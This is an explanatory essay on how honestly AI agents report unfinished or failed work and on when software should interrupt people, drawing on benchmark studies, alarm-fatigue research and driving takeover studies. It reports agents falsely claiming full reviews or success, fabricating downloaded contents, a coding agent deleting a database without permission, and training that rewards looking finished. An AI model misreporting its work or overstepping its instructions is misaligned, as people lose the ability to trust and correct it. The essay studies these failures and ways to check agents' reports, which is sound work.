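An agent should find it easy to report which files it opened, because its log lists them, even though estimating whether an answer is right can be hard. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reporting with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to write a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, review a cloud configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

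The tasks were feasible, since nothing was broken or missing and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and put no pressure on them to hide anything. A program then listed the files that had appeared in each agent's working material, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. A language model compared the agent's report with this list.

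Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or because it didn't mention the gap. The table gives the share of all runs for four of the models and for the whole set:

| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
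|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The models misled people in different ways. When Opus 5 left files unread, it either said so or made a false claim, while Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention it. Silence and a false claim would have much the same effect on the clerk.

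False claims often hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. They missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it, and only 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

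More capable models from the same company weren't more honest about incomplete reviews. In a separate experiment with six models, making agents share the work with "subagents" (other agents that the main one assigns work to) increased the number of complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the reports on incomplete ones were still misleading.

These rates apply to demanding reviews of many files, and Smyth and colleagues warn against extending them to all agent tasks. They made the tasks large because agents didn't reliably show the behaviour on simpler ones. The results look much worse than those of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents rarely made unsupported claims under neutral prompts when a tool had visibly failed. The difference may be that a broken tool produces an error message, whereas nothing signals that an agent never opened a file. If so, the clerk can expect the agent to tell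 her about the five locked invoices, but perhaps not about a sixth that it overlooked.

The experiment can't show whether these agents knew that their reports were false. The log was in their working material, but they may have written their reports without consulting it. The clerk gets a false report either way, but a prompt to check the log before writing might prevent careless errors without preventing deliberate misreporting to look successful.

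### Claims that the job is done

An AI system can also falsely report that it completed a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success" and gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card when the database contains no refund.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a test called tau2-bench. Agents ended 45% of failed airline conversations and 48% of failed retail ones by falsely claiming success. Customers don't know which conversations failed, so they also need to know how often a claim of success is false. The airline tasks produced 1,404 successful conversations and about 177 false claims of success. If agents also claimed success in every successful airline conversation, about one in nine of their claims was false.

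The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. On telephone-service tasks, the share across all models was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks could also check whether a fix had worked, which may have reduced false claims. Advani had only one such set of tasks and treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

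On AppWorld, a test that involves personal apps such as email and payments, agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Of 1,879 failed attempts with such a record, the agents marked 75.8% as successes. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. These agents only had to record a status, so the polite language of customer service can't be the only reason agents report false success.

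Other language models were bad at catching false success, even when Advani gave them the full requirements of the task, because they took confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done. The best of them caught 13% of the false successes when it flagged the 10% of customer-service conversations it found most suspicious. A simple program that had learned which words tend to accompany false success caught 72%, although half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms and it did worse on a kind of business it hadn't seen. So a second AI that reads the first one's report and decides whether it sounds finished is unlikely to help the clerk much. The program that Yang and colleagues built to check work reports did much better by comparing each claim with the agent's records.

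### Newer models

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested several successors to the OverclaimBench models on tasks that a weaker model had left in a bad state, for example by cheating on software tests or writing a false record. To pass, the successor had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that the model could solve alone.

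| Model | Passed when taking over bad work |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% |

All five models passed every test of whether they would report a teammate's misconduct, so they seem willing to deliver bad news about others. The lower scores in the table may come from poor checking or poor repairs as well as from false claims. Because another model produced the bad work, the results don't show how candid these models are about their own work.

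Developers themselves now measure how honestly their systems report failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports) published with Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in its coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, cites Anthropic's June 2026 card for a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

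That would be a large improvement, but it evidently didn't extend to every kind of report. Fable 5, which the card covers, falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

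### What users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these complaints into 23 kinds of failure, a taxonomy they call MANDATE. About one complaint in ten was about an agent that misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

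Seventy-three experienced users then read short scenarios and each rated five kinds of failure. They generally judged the kinds they thought harder to notice as more severe (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They considered misreported actions both severe and hard to notice. They thought it less serious when an agent asked for permission too often or stopped too early.

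These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show how often people miss such failures in practice. Some of the correlation may also arise because people think a failure is worse if it is likely to go unseen. But the study suggests that users' complaints are an unreliable guide to how often agents misreport their work, because people who never discover a false report can't post about it and would tell a researcher that it had never happened to them.

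Participants often dealt with misreporting by checking the work themselves. One whose agent went beyond its task now reviews the file changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

### Training that rewards looking finished

A likely cause of false reports is that training rewards them. Developers improve agents by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the attempts that a person or program grades highly. Suppose an agent is asked to review a set of files, and a grader who reads only its final report gives 1 point for a complete review and 0.4 for an honest partial one. An agent that skipped some files will get a higher score by claiming that it read them all. Even if the grader sometimes checks the log and gives nothing for a false claim, the false claim still earns a higher score on average than the honest report if the grader catches it less than 60% of the time.

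An AI agent could also learn to make false reports without being rewarded for dishonesty. If its training tasks are short enough that it always finishes them, it earns the same reward for reporting the work it did as for saying the work is done regardless. The agent may learn the second habit, and nobody will see the difference until it gets a task long enough that it stops early.

Smyth and colleagues raise both possibilities but didn't test either. The first has some direct support, since they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. To test them, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, showing graders only the report from one copy and the full log from the other, and then compare how honestly each copy reports unfinished work.

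The same pressure can lead an agent to fabricate the evidence that people use to check it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) studied agents faced with broken tools and missing files, and describes one that claims to have downloaded a file when it has made up the contents. If the invoice agent did this with the five locked files, the clerk could compare the goods side by side and find that they matched.

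### Written rules, admissions and confessions

Developers tell their models to report failure. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent for its models, ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. By either standard, "Done" is an unacceptable report on the 200 invoices. The OverclaimBench results show that models can fall far short of these rules.

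A more direct approach is to train models to admit failure. Smyth and colleagues describe how OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it had failed. OpenAI reported that this reduced the problem, but the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This may be because impossible tasks teach a model to admit when it couldn't do something, while a file review requires it to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

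In December 2025, OpenAI described another method, called confessions. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. During training, a grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model has no incentive to protect its answer by leaving a shortcut out of the confession. OpenAI found that a version of GPT-5 often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

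A confession could tell the clerk about the ten guesses and any file the agent had skipped, if her software showed it to her. It couldn't reveal the Northfield error, because the agent has nothing to confess. For some failures, honesty also comes too late to prevent the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding agent made by Replit told a business founder, "I deleted the entire database without permission."

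Some reports don't need to depend on the agent's honesty. Ordinary software can compare the folder of invoices with the log and attach a list of the files that the agent never opened. This check would have exposed every false claim of a full review that Smyth and colleagues counted, since they found those claims in much the same way. It wouldn't show whether the agent had read the files carefully. In about one in six of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

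### What would justify relying on a self-report

A convincing test would use tasks like the user's own and compare each report with an independent record of what happened. It would also count false alarms, since an agent that marked all 200 invoices as doubtful would never falsely claim success. It would need to include ordinary work as well as benchmarks, because a model may behave better than usual when a task looks like a test.

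The quicker a match is to check, the more reliable the agent's word has to be before the clerk should accept it without checking. If a check takes five minutes, she can skip it when the chance of an error is below about 8%. About 35 randomly chosen matches in a row without an error would be good evidence of that, because she would see such a run only about one time in twenty if the true error rate were 8% or more. If side-by-side documents cut the check to 20 seconds, it is worth making unless the chance of an error is below about 0.6%. She would then need about 540 matches in a row without an error, which is nearly three months of the matches the agent calls nearly certain.

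Checking 540 matches at 20 seconds each would take three hours, which is manageable. If Northfield mistypes an order number every month, the clerk would find an error in the first month and the agent would fail the test. She could then keep checking Northfield's invoices and start a separate count for the other suppliers, restarting that count whenever an update changes the agent.

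## When and how often to interrupt

An agent that reports its doubts accurately still has to choose when to report them. Suppose the invoice agent finds its first missing order number while the clerk is on the phone to the bank. It could message her immediately, and again for each of the nine that follow. It could finish the job and put everything in one report. Or it could keep a running list on a side screen that she can check when she likes.

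Designers disagree about when and how often a system should interrupt people. Some want it to warn early and often, so that people have time to prevent a mistake or prepare for it. Others want warnings only when they matter, because people start to ignore a system that interrupts them needlessly. Still others would display the system's state constantly, so that it never has to interrupt anyone. The evidence for these positions comes from very different kinds of work, which explains some of the disagreement.

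### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and fails at 50 of them. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alerts, or 32%, are real. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. The detector is fairly good, but successes outnumber failures 19 to 1, so the 10% of successes it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of failures it catches.

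This value depends on how often the agent fails. If it failed at 500 tasks, 90% of the same detector's alerts would be real. If a better agent failed at only five, about 4% would be. An update that improves the agent can therefore turn a useful but unchanged detector into a nuisance.

Alerts may be worth checking even if most are false. If a check takes the clerk five minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour of her time, checking all 140 alerts takes under 12 hours and saves 45 hours. With the better agent, checking about 104 alerts would take nearly nine hours and save only four or five hours, so she should ignore them.

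The designer could also make the detector stricter, so that it catches 60% of the 50 failures and flags 1% of the successes. About three quarters of its 40 alerts would be real, but it would miss 20 failures instead of five. If the clerk checks every alert, she spends about 23 hours on checks and corrections with the stricter detector, compared with 17 with the original. But if the original detector's false alerts lead her to ignore half of all its alerts at random, her total with it rises to 33 hours. Whether to warn often or rarely therefore depends on how people respond to false alarms.

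### How people treat unreliable alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports experiments on how people respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, without being able to inspect it. The proportion of bad containers varied by group, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were real.

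When 70% or 90% of the alarms were real, most people responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 people in the other three groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some, and only three responded to all. Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect.

Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in this game. A wrong response lost as many points as a missed bad container, and most alarms were false, so responding to them would have lost points. People who ignored them also had more time for the arithmetic. The clerk loses twelve times as much from an error as from a check, so ignoring alarms would hurt her.

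In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let people inspect the container before deciding, which greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The benefit remained when inspection took more effort, although workload from other tasks affected it. This is another reason to put evidence beside an alert. The clerk is less likely to dismiss "Invoice 45 may be wrong" if the goods listed on the invoice and on the order appear next to it.

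### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff who hear too many alarms can become desensitized and miss the ones that matter, which is known as alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care and had nurse scientists examine 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms of all kinds, and 88.8% of the rhythm alarms that the nurses examined were false, according to a summary by Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015) in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*.

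An alarm can also be correct without needing attention. HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* describes a study of video from a children's hospital, in which 38 nurses cared for 100 patients. Almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only 50, or about one in 235, were critical. Nurses responded to the critical ones in about a minute on average, but took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of all alarms. These nurses evidently had some way to tell which alarms mattered, so their slow average response doesn't prove they were careless.

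Doctors often dismiss software warnings about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring danger or that many of the warnings are unnecessary.

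Doctors may stop heeding even the most severe warnings if the software shows them too often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug-interaction alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination, two kinds of blood thinner, produced almost half the alerts. Refining the rule for that combination might do more to keep doctors' attention than any redesign of the warning box.

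Too many alerts can be dangerous. Before a 2009 train collision in Washington, DC, a faulty track circuit kept the control system from detecting a stopped train. The system produced about 8,000 alerts a week about such faults, and federal investigators concluded that dispatchers would have been thoroughly desensitized to them.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A designer can grade alerts by how likely a signal is, instead of choosing between a sensitive detector and a strict one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this in 1988 under the name "likelihood alarm displays". Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal, and an automatic monitor showed how likely a signal was. The displays could help people divide their attention better without necessarily adding to the demands on it. However, the experiment had only four participants.

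Wiczorek and Manzey published a larger test in 2014, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, using 60 people and a similar simulated plant. For half of them, every alert was a red alarm. For the others, the system split the same number of alerts into 16 red alarms, of which 14 were real, and 52 amber warnings that the product was "possibly" faulty. Half of each group could inspect the container before responding.

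| | Red alarms only | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired at once, no inspection possible | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired at once, inspection possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Inspected first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people couldn't inspect the containers, grading the alerts led to fewer wrong decisions. When they could, both groups made about equally few wrong decisions, but people with graded alerts saved time by inspecting fewer containers. People with graded alerts also completed more chemical orders whether or not they could inspect, and they trusted their system more. Adding more grades may help further. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) found fewer wrong decisions with four grades than with three.

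Grading mostly moves the cry-wolf effect to the amber warnings, which people without the option to inspect tended to ignore. Suppose 30 of the detector's 140 alerts are red, with 27 real, and the other 110 are amber, with 18 real. The clerk can find 27 of the agent's 50 failures, or 54%, in two and a half hours by checking only the red alerts. But an amber alert is still real 16% of the time, twice the 8% needed to justify a five-minute check. If she treats amber alerts as safe to ignore, she will miss 18 failures.

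### How long drivers need

False alarms are a reason to interrupt people less often, but driving research shows why interruptions must not come too late. Some automated cars let the driver look away from the road until the car makes a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The time budget is the time between this request and the moment the car reaches the limit of what it can handle.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers began to brake, steer or press the takeover button after 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These are some of the conditions that made a difference:

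| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
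| Driver could anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, for sound and vibration, and for anticipation each came from five studies or fewer. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

Drivers respond more slowly when they are given more time, so the figures partly reflect how much drivers hurry. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to rush. Drivers can also respond quickly but poorly, because they may grab the wheel before they understand the traffic.

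A car should give drivers more time to take over than they need to make their first move. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds. In the examples it analysed, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time was an average of six seconds longer. Designing for the average driver is unsafe because a minority of drivers need much longer than the rest.

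Liang and colleagues say that results improve as the time budget grows past what the driver needs, but worsen if it becomes much too long. A driver who gets a request well before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and decide not to respond. The best timing also depends on speed. In one study they discuss, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car set each time budget by predicting how long the driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. If it expected a driver who is reading to need four seconds, it might add six and make the request ten seconds ahead. The car could make this prediction using sensors on the wheel and pedals and cameras that track the driver's eyes. The idea is sensible, but they say researchers still have to establish how large the buffer should be for different drivers and situations.

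### What the law requires of a takeover request

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must prompt the driver to take over, and do so early enough to stop safely beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. For an unforeseen event, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds of the first prompt. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop by itself. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the first prompt before slowing, but it can start sooner if it has a severe fault.

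At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. No sensor can guarantee that much notice of every obstacle, so the regulation also requires the car to handle an imminent collision itself.

A software agent can usually stop at once without endangering anyone, so it is less dangerous if a person doesn't respond to it. When it can stop safely, it doesn't need to rush the person with an early warning about a problem that may never arise.

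### Showing doubt before the request

A car can also prepare the driver for a takeover without interrupting. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers a row of seven bars indicating how well the automation could handle the driving. Compared with drivers without the bars, these drivers took over faster when they had to, even though they looked away from the road for longer. They also trusted the automation less, which was probably an improvement, since the driver would soon have to take over.

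In another 2013 experiment, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a symbol whenever the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, and they understood the situation better. *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, found that drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty, so a display can convey more than two levels.

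Giving a reason can help too, if the message is short. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. Before it braked, drivers heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

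The messages with both parts were the safest but also the least pleasant, so designers have to weigh safety against annoyance. A driver who dislikes the messages may turn them off and lose their protection. For something as urgent as an obstacle, safety should come first. For the clerk's routine invoices, the shorter message is probably better, because she can open the details herself.

The timing of an explanation also matters. DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* reports University of Michigan research in which explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted. "Explanations after the fact don't seem to do much," said Lionel Robert, one of the researchers. Even if a late explanation doesn't increase trust, it can still help the clerk repair a mistake.

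### A display that is always there

The best-known plan for a constant display comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who published a model of agent transparency in 2014. They based it on Endsley's account of situation awareness, which separates noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Their model has three matching levels:

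| Level | What the display shows | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, current state and actions | Matching invoice 88; 87 done |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it is working under | No order number, so comparing amounts |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain it is | Probably order 4127, about 60% likely |

In a 2016 experiment, Mercado and colleagues tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended two plans, and the person decided whether its first choice was the better one. People made better choices as the display added more of the model's levels. They also trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

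More information can also make a display worse. Wright and colleagues had people supervise a convoy with help from a route-planning agent. People were less likely to accept the agent's bad suggestions when it gave its reasons, but they became complacent again when it added details that were hard to interpret.

In both experiments, the agent's recommendations were central to the person's task, so people had good reason to look at the display, whereas the clerk has other work. The National Academies committee observed that transparency helps only after someone has turned their attention to the system. A side screen could show all three levels for invoice 88 and still not help her while she is on the telephone. A constant display can replace many updates, but she still needs an alert for anything she must see at once.

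A more recent experiment gives another reason for modest expectations. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), 279 people played a game in which they walked to one of several work stations while an AI "fetcher" tried to guess which one and bring the right tool. The fetcher started with equal probabilities for all stations. Each time the player moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to total 100%. It settled on a station once that station's probability passed 95%.

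Some players could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest couldn't see it at all. The three groups took almost the same number of steps and amount of time, and were about equally satisfied. The display added no measurable mental load.

The benefit appeared only in what people wrote afterwards. Of those without the display, 36% described being confused by the fetcher, while 49% of those who always had it described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the evidence is weak because a language model identified the themes in the answers, with one of the researchers checking them, and satisfaction scores did not differ significantly.

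One likely explanation is that the display showed people little they could use. They already knew which station they wanted, and they could see where the fetcher was going. The drivers with the seven bars learned that they might soon have to take over from the car, which they couldn't easily see for themselves. The clerk gains little from watching "Matching invoice 88", but she could use a line such as "30 of the first 50 invoices have no order number".

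Amitai and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a robot asked people about their intentions. People experienced the question as an interruption, even though it had no measured effect on their work. An agent's questions can annoy people without slowing them down, so measuring only speed would miss the annoyance.

### When to act, ask or wait

In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described a rule for deciding whether to interrupt. He was building LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted its help, then acted, asked first or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value.

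Suppose the invoice agent could write to the supplier of a locked file, but doesn't know whether the clerk wants it to. If she does and the agent waits, she loses ten minutes writing the email herself. If she doesn't and the agent writes anyway, she spends 30 minutes smoothing things over with the supplier. A question costs her two minutes either way. If *p* is the probability that she wants the email, the expected costs are:

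| Choice | Expected cost in minutes | At *p* = 10% | At *p* = 60% | At *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the email | 30 × (1 − *p*) | 27 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 10 × *p* | 1 | 6 | 9.5 |

The agent should wait if *p* is below 20%, ask if *p* is between 20% and about 93%, and write the email if *p* is higher. Asking is useful across most of the range because a short question does little harm compared with either mistake.

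The range in which the agent should ask shrinks when the clerk is busy. If a question takes five minutes of her time because she loses her place in another task, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 50% and 83%. If it takes more than seven and a half minutes, the agent should never ask, and should write the email if *p* is above 75% and otherwise wait. When to ask therefore depends on how busy she is as well as on how unsure the agent is. LookOut estimated how long people spent reading a message before they were ready for an offer of help, and tried not to interrupt sooner.

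The rule's weak point is *p*. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the clerk wants the email, but is right only 80% of the time when it is that confident. It will write the email and lose six minutes on average, when asking would have taken two. Overconfidence makes the agent ask too rarely, and following the rule more carefully won't correct this. The harm from a mistake and the burden of a question are also uncertain, and they differ between people. A designer can allow for both problems by requiring the agent to ask before any action that is hard to undo, however confident it is.

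### How often coding agents ask, and how people respond

Coding agents interrupt people either to ask what they want or to ask permission before actions such as running a command or deleting a file. Both kinds of request stop the work, but people seem to treat them very differently.

Permission requests resemble the drug alerts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of them. The figure doesn't show how many people read the requests first, and most of the actions were presumably harmless. But someone who has approved 50 safe commands in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

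Many people stop approving individual actions. In an analysis published in February 2026, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention if they are watching, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many problems they missed.

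To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic uses a second model that reviews actions and stops only the ones that look dangerous. In the company's tests, it wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with these error rates would stop 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones, so only about one stop in six would involve a dangerous action. People would face far fewer interruptions than if they were asked about all 100,000 actions, but they might still become careless about the stops. They also wouldn't be asked about the 17 dangerous actions the reviewer missed.

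The questions agents ask about the work itself are more encouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Asking more on harder tasks is the right general pattern, but these results don't show whether each question came at the right point or whether the agent should have asked others.

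To test that, researchers need tasks in which they know what is missing. In 2025, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from descriptions of real software problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Agents that asked questions solved many more of the vague problems than agents that didn't. But the models struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones, and they tended not to ask unless the prompt encouraged them to. These were early models by today's standards, so the size of the problem has probably changed, but the experiment shows that an agent can use answers well without knowing when it needs to ask.

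The same weakness appears in ordinary conversation. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models made fewer of the small checks that people use to confirm they understand each other. The models appeared to assume that they and the other person already agreed. Other research it cites found that people give AI models infrequent, low-quality feedback, so an agent that relies on the clerk to correct a misunderstanding may go uncorrected for a long time.

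During a long task, an instruction can also go out of date while the agent is still following it. The clerk might tell the agent on Monday to match invoices by amount, then learn on Wednesday that a large supplier has started adding delivery charges. The instruction is still in the agent's files, but it no longer makes sense. Lindley and colleagues recommend sending relevant changes to the people who need them and adding checkpoints at key moments, instead of assuming that everyone who can open the same files understands them the same way. They drew this framework from studies of two teams and their own work with agents, and nobody has tested whether it prevents mistakes.

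Users may tolerate more questions than designers fear. People surveyed by Mittal and colleagues considered it less serious for an agent to ask permission too often than to misreport its actions. But they were judging scenarios, and someone who has answered 40 questions in a morning might feel differently.

### When the invoice agent should interrupt

For the 200 invoices, the agent could combine the three approaches by letting the timing depend on what the clerk could still change:

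| Event | When to tell her |
|---|---|
| The first invoice with no order number | At her next pause, before guessing the others |
| The locked file for $90,000 | The same morning, because the supplier needs time to reply |
| The other locked files and remaining guesses | In one report at the end |
| A Northfield match | Beside the match, when she opens it |
| A payment that depends on a guess | Before paying, and only with her approval |
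| The other routine matches | Never, though a page she can open shows the running count |

The agent should ask its early question about order numbers, the one most likely to seem unnecessary, if a five-minute interruption has even a one-in-ten chance of saving her most of the work of correcting its guesses. Checking the ten guesses and finding the right orders for the four wrong ones would take her 110 minutes. She might know, for example, that the supplier prints its order numbers on the delivery notes. If she says she doesn't know, the agent shouldn't ask again at the second invoice.
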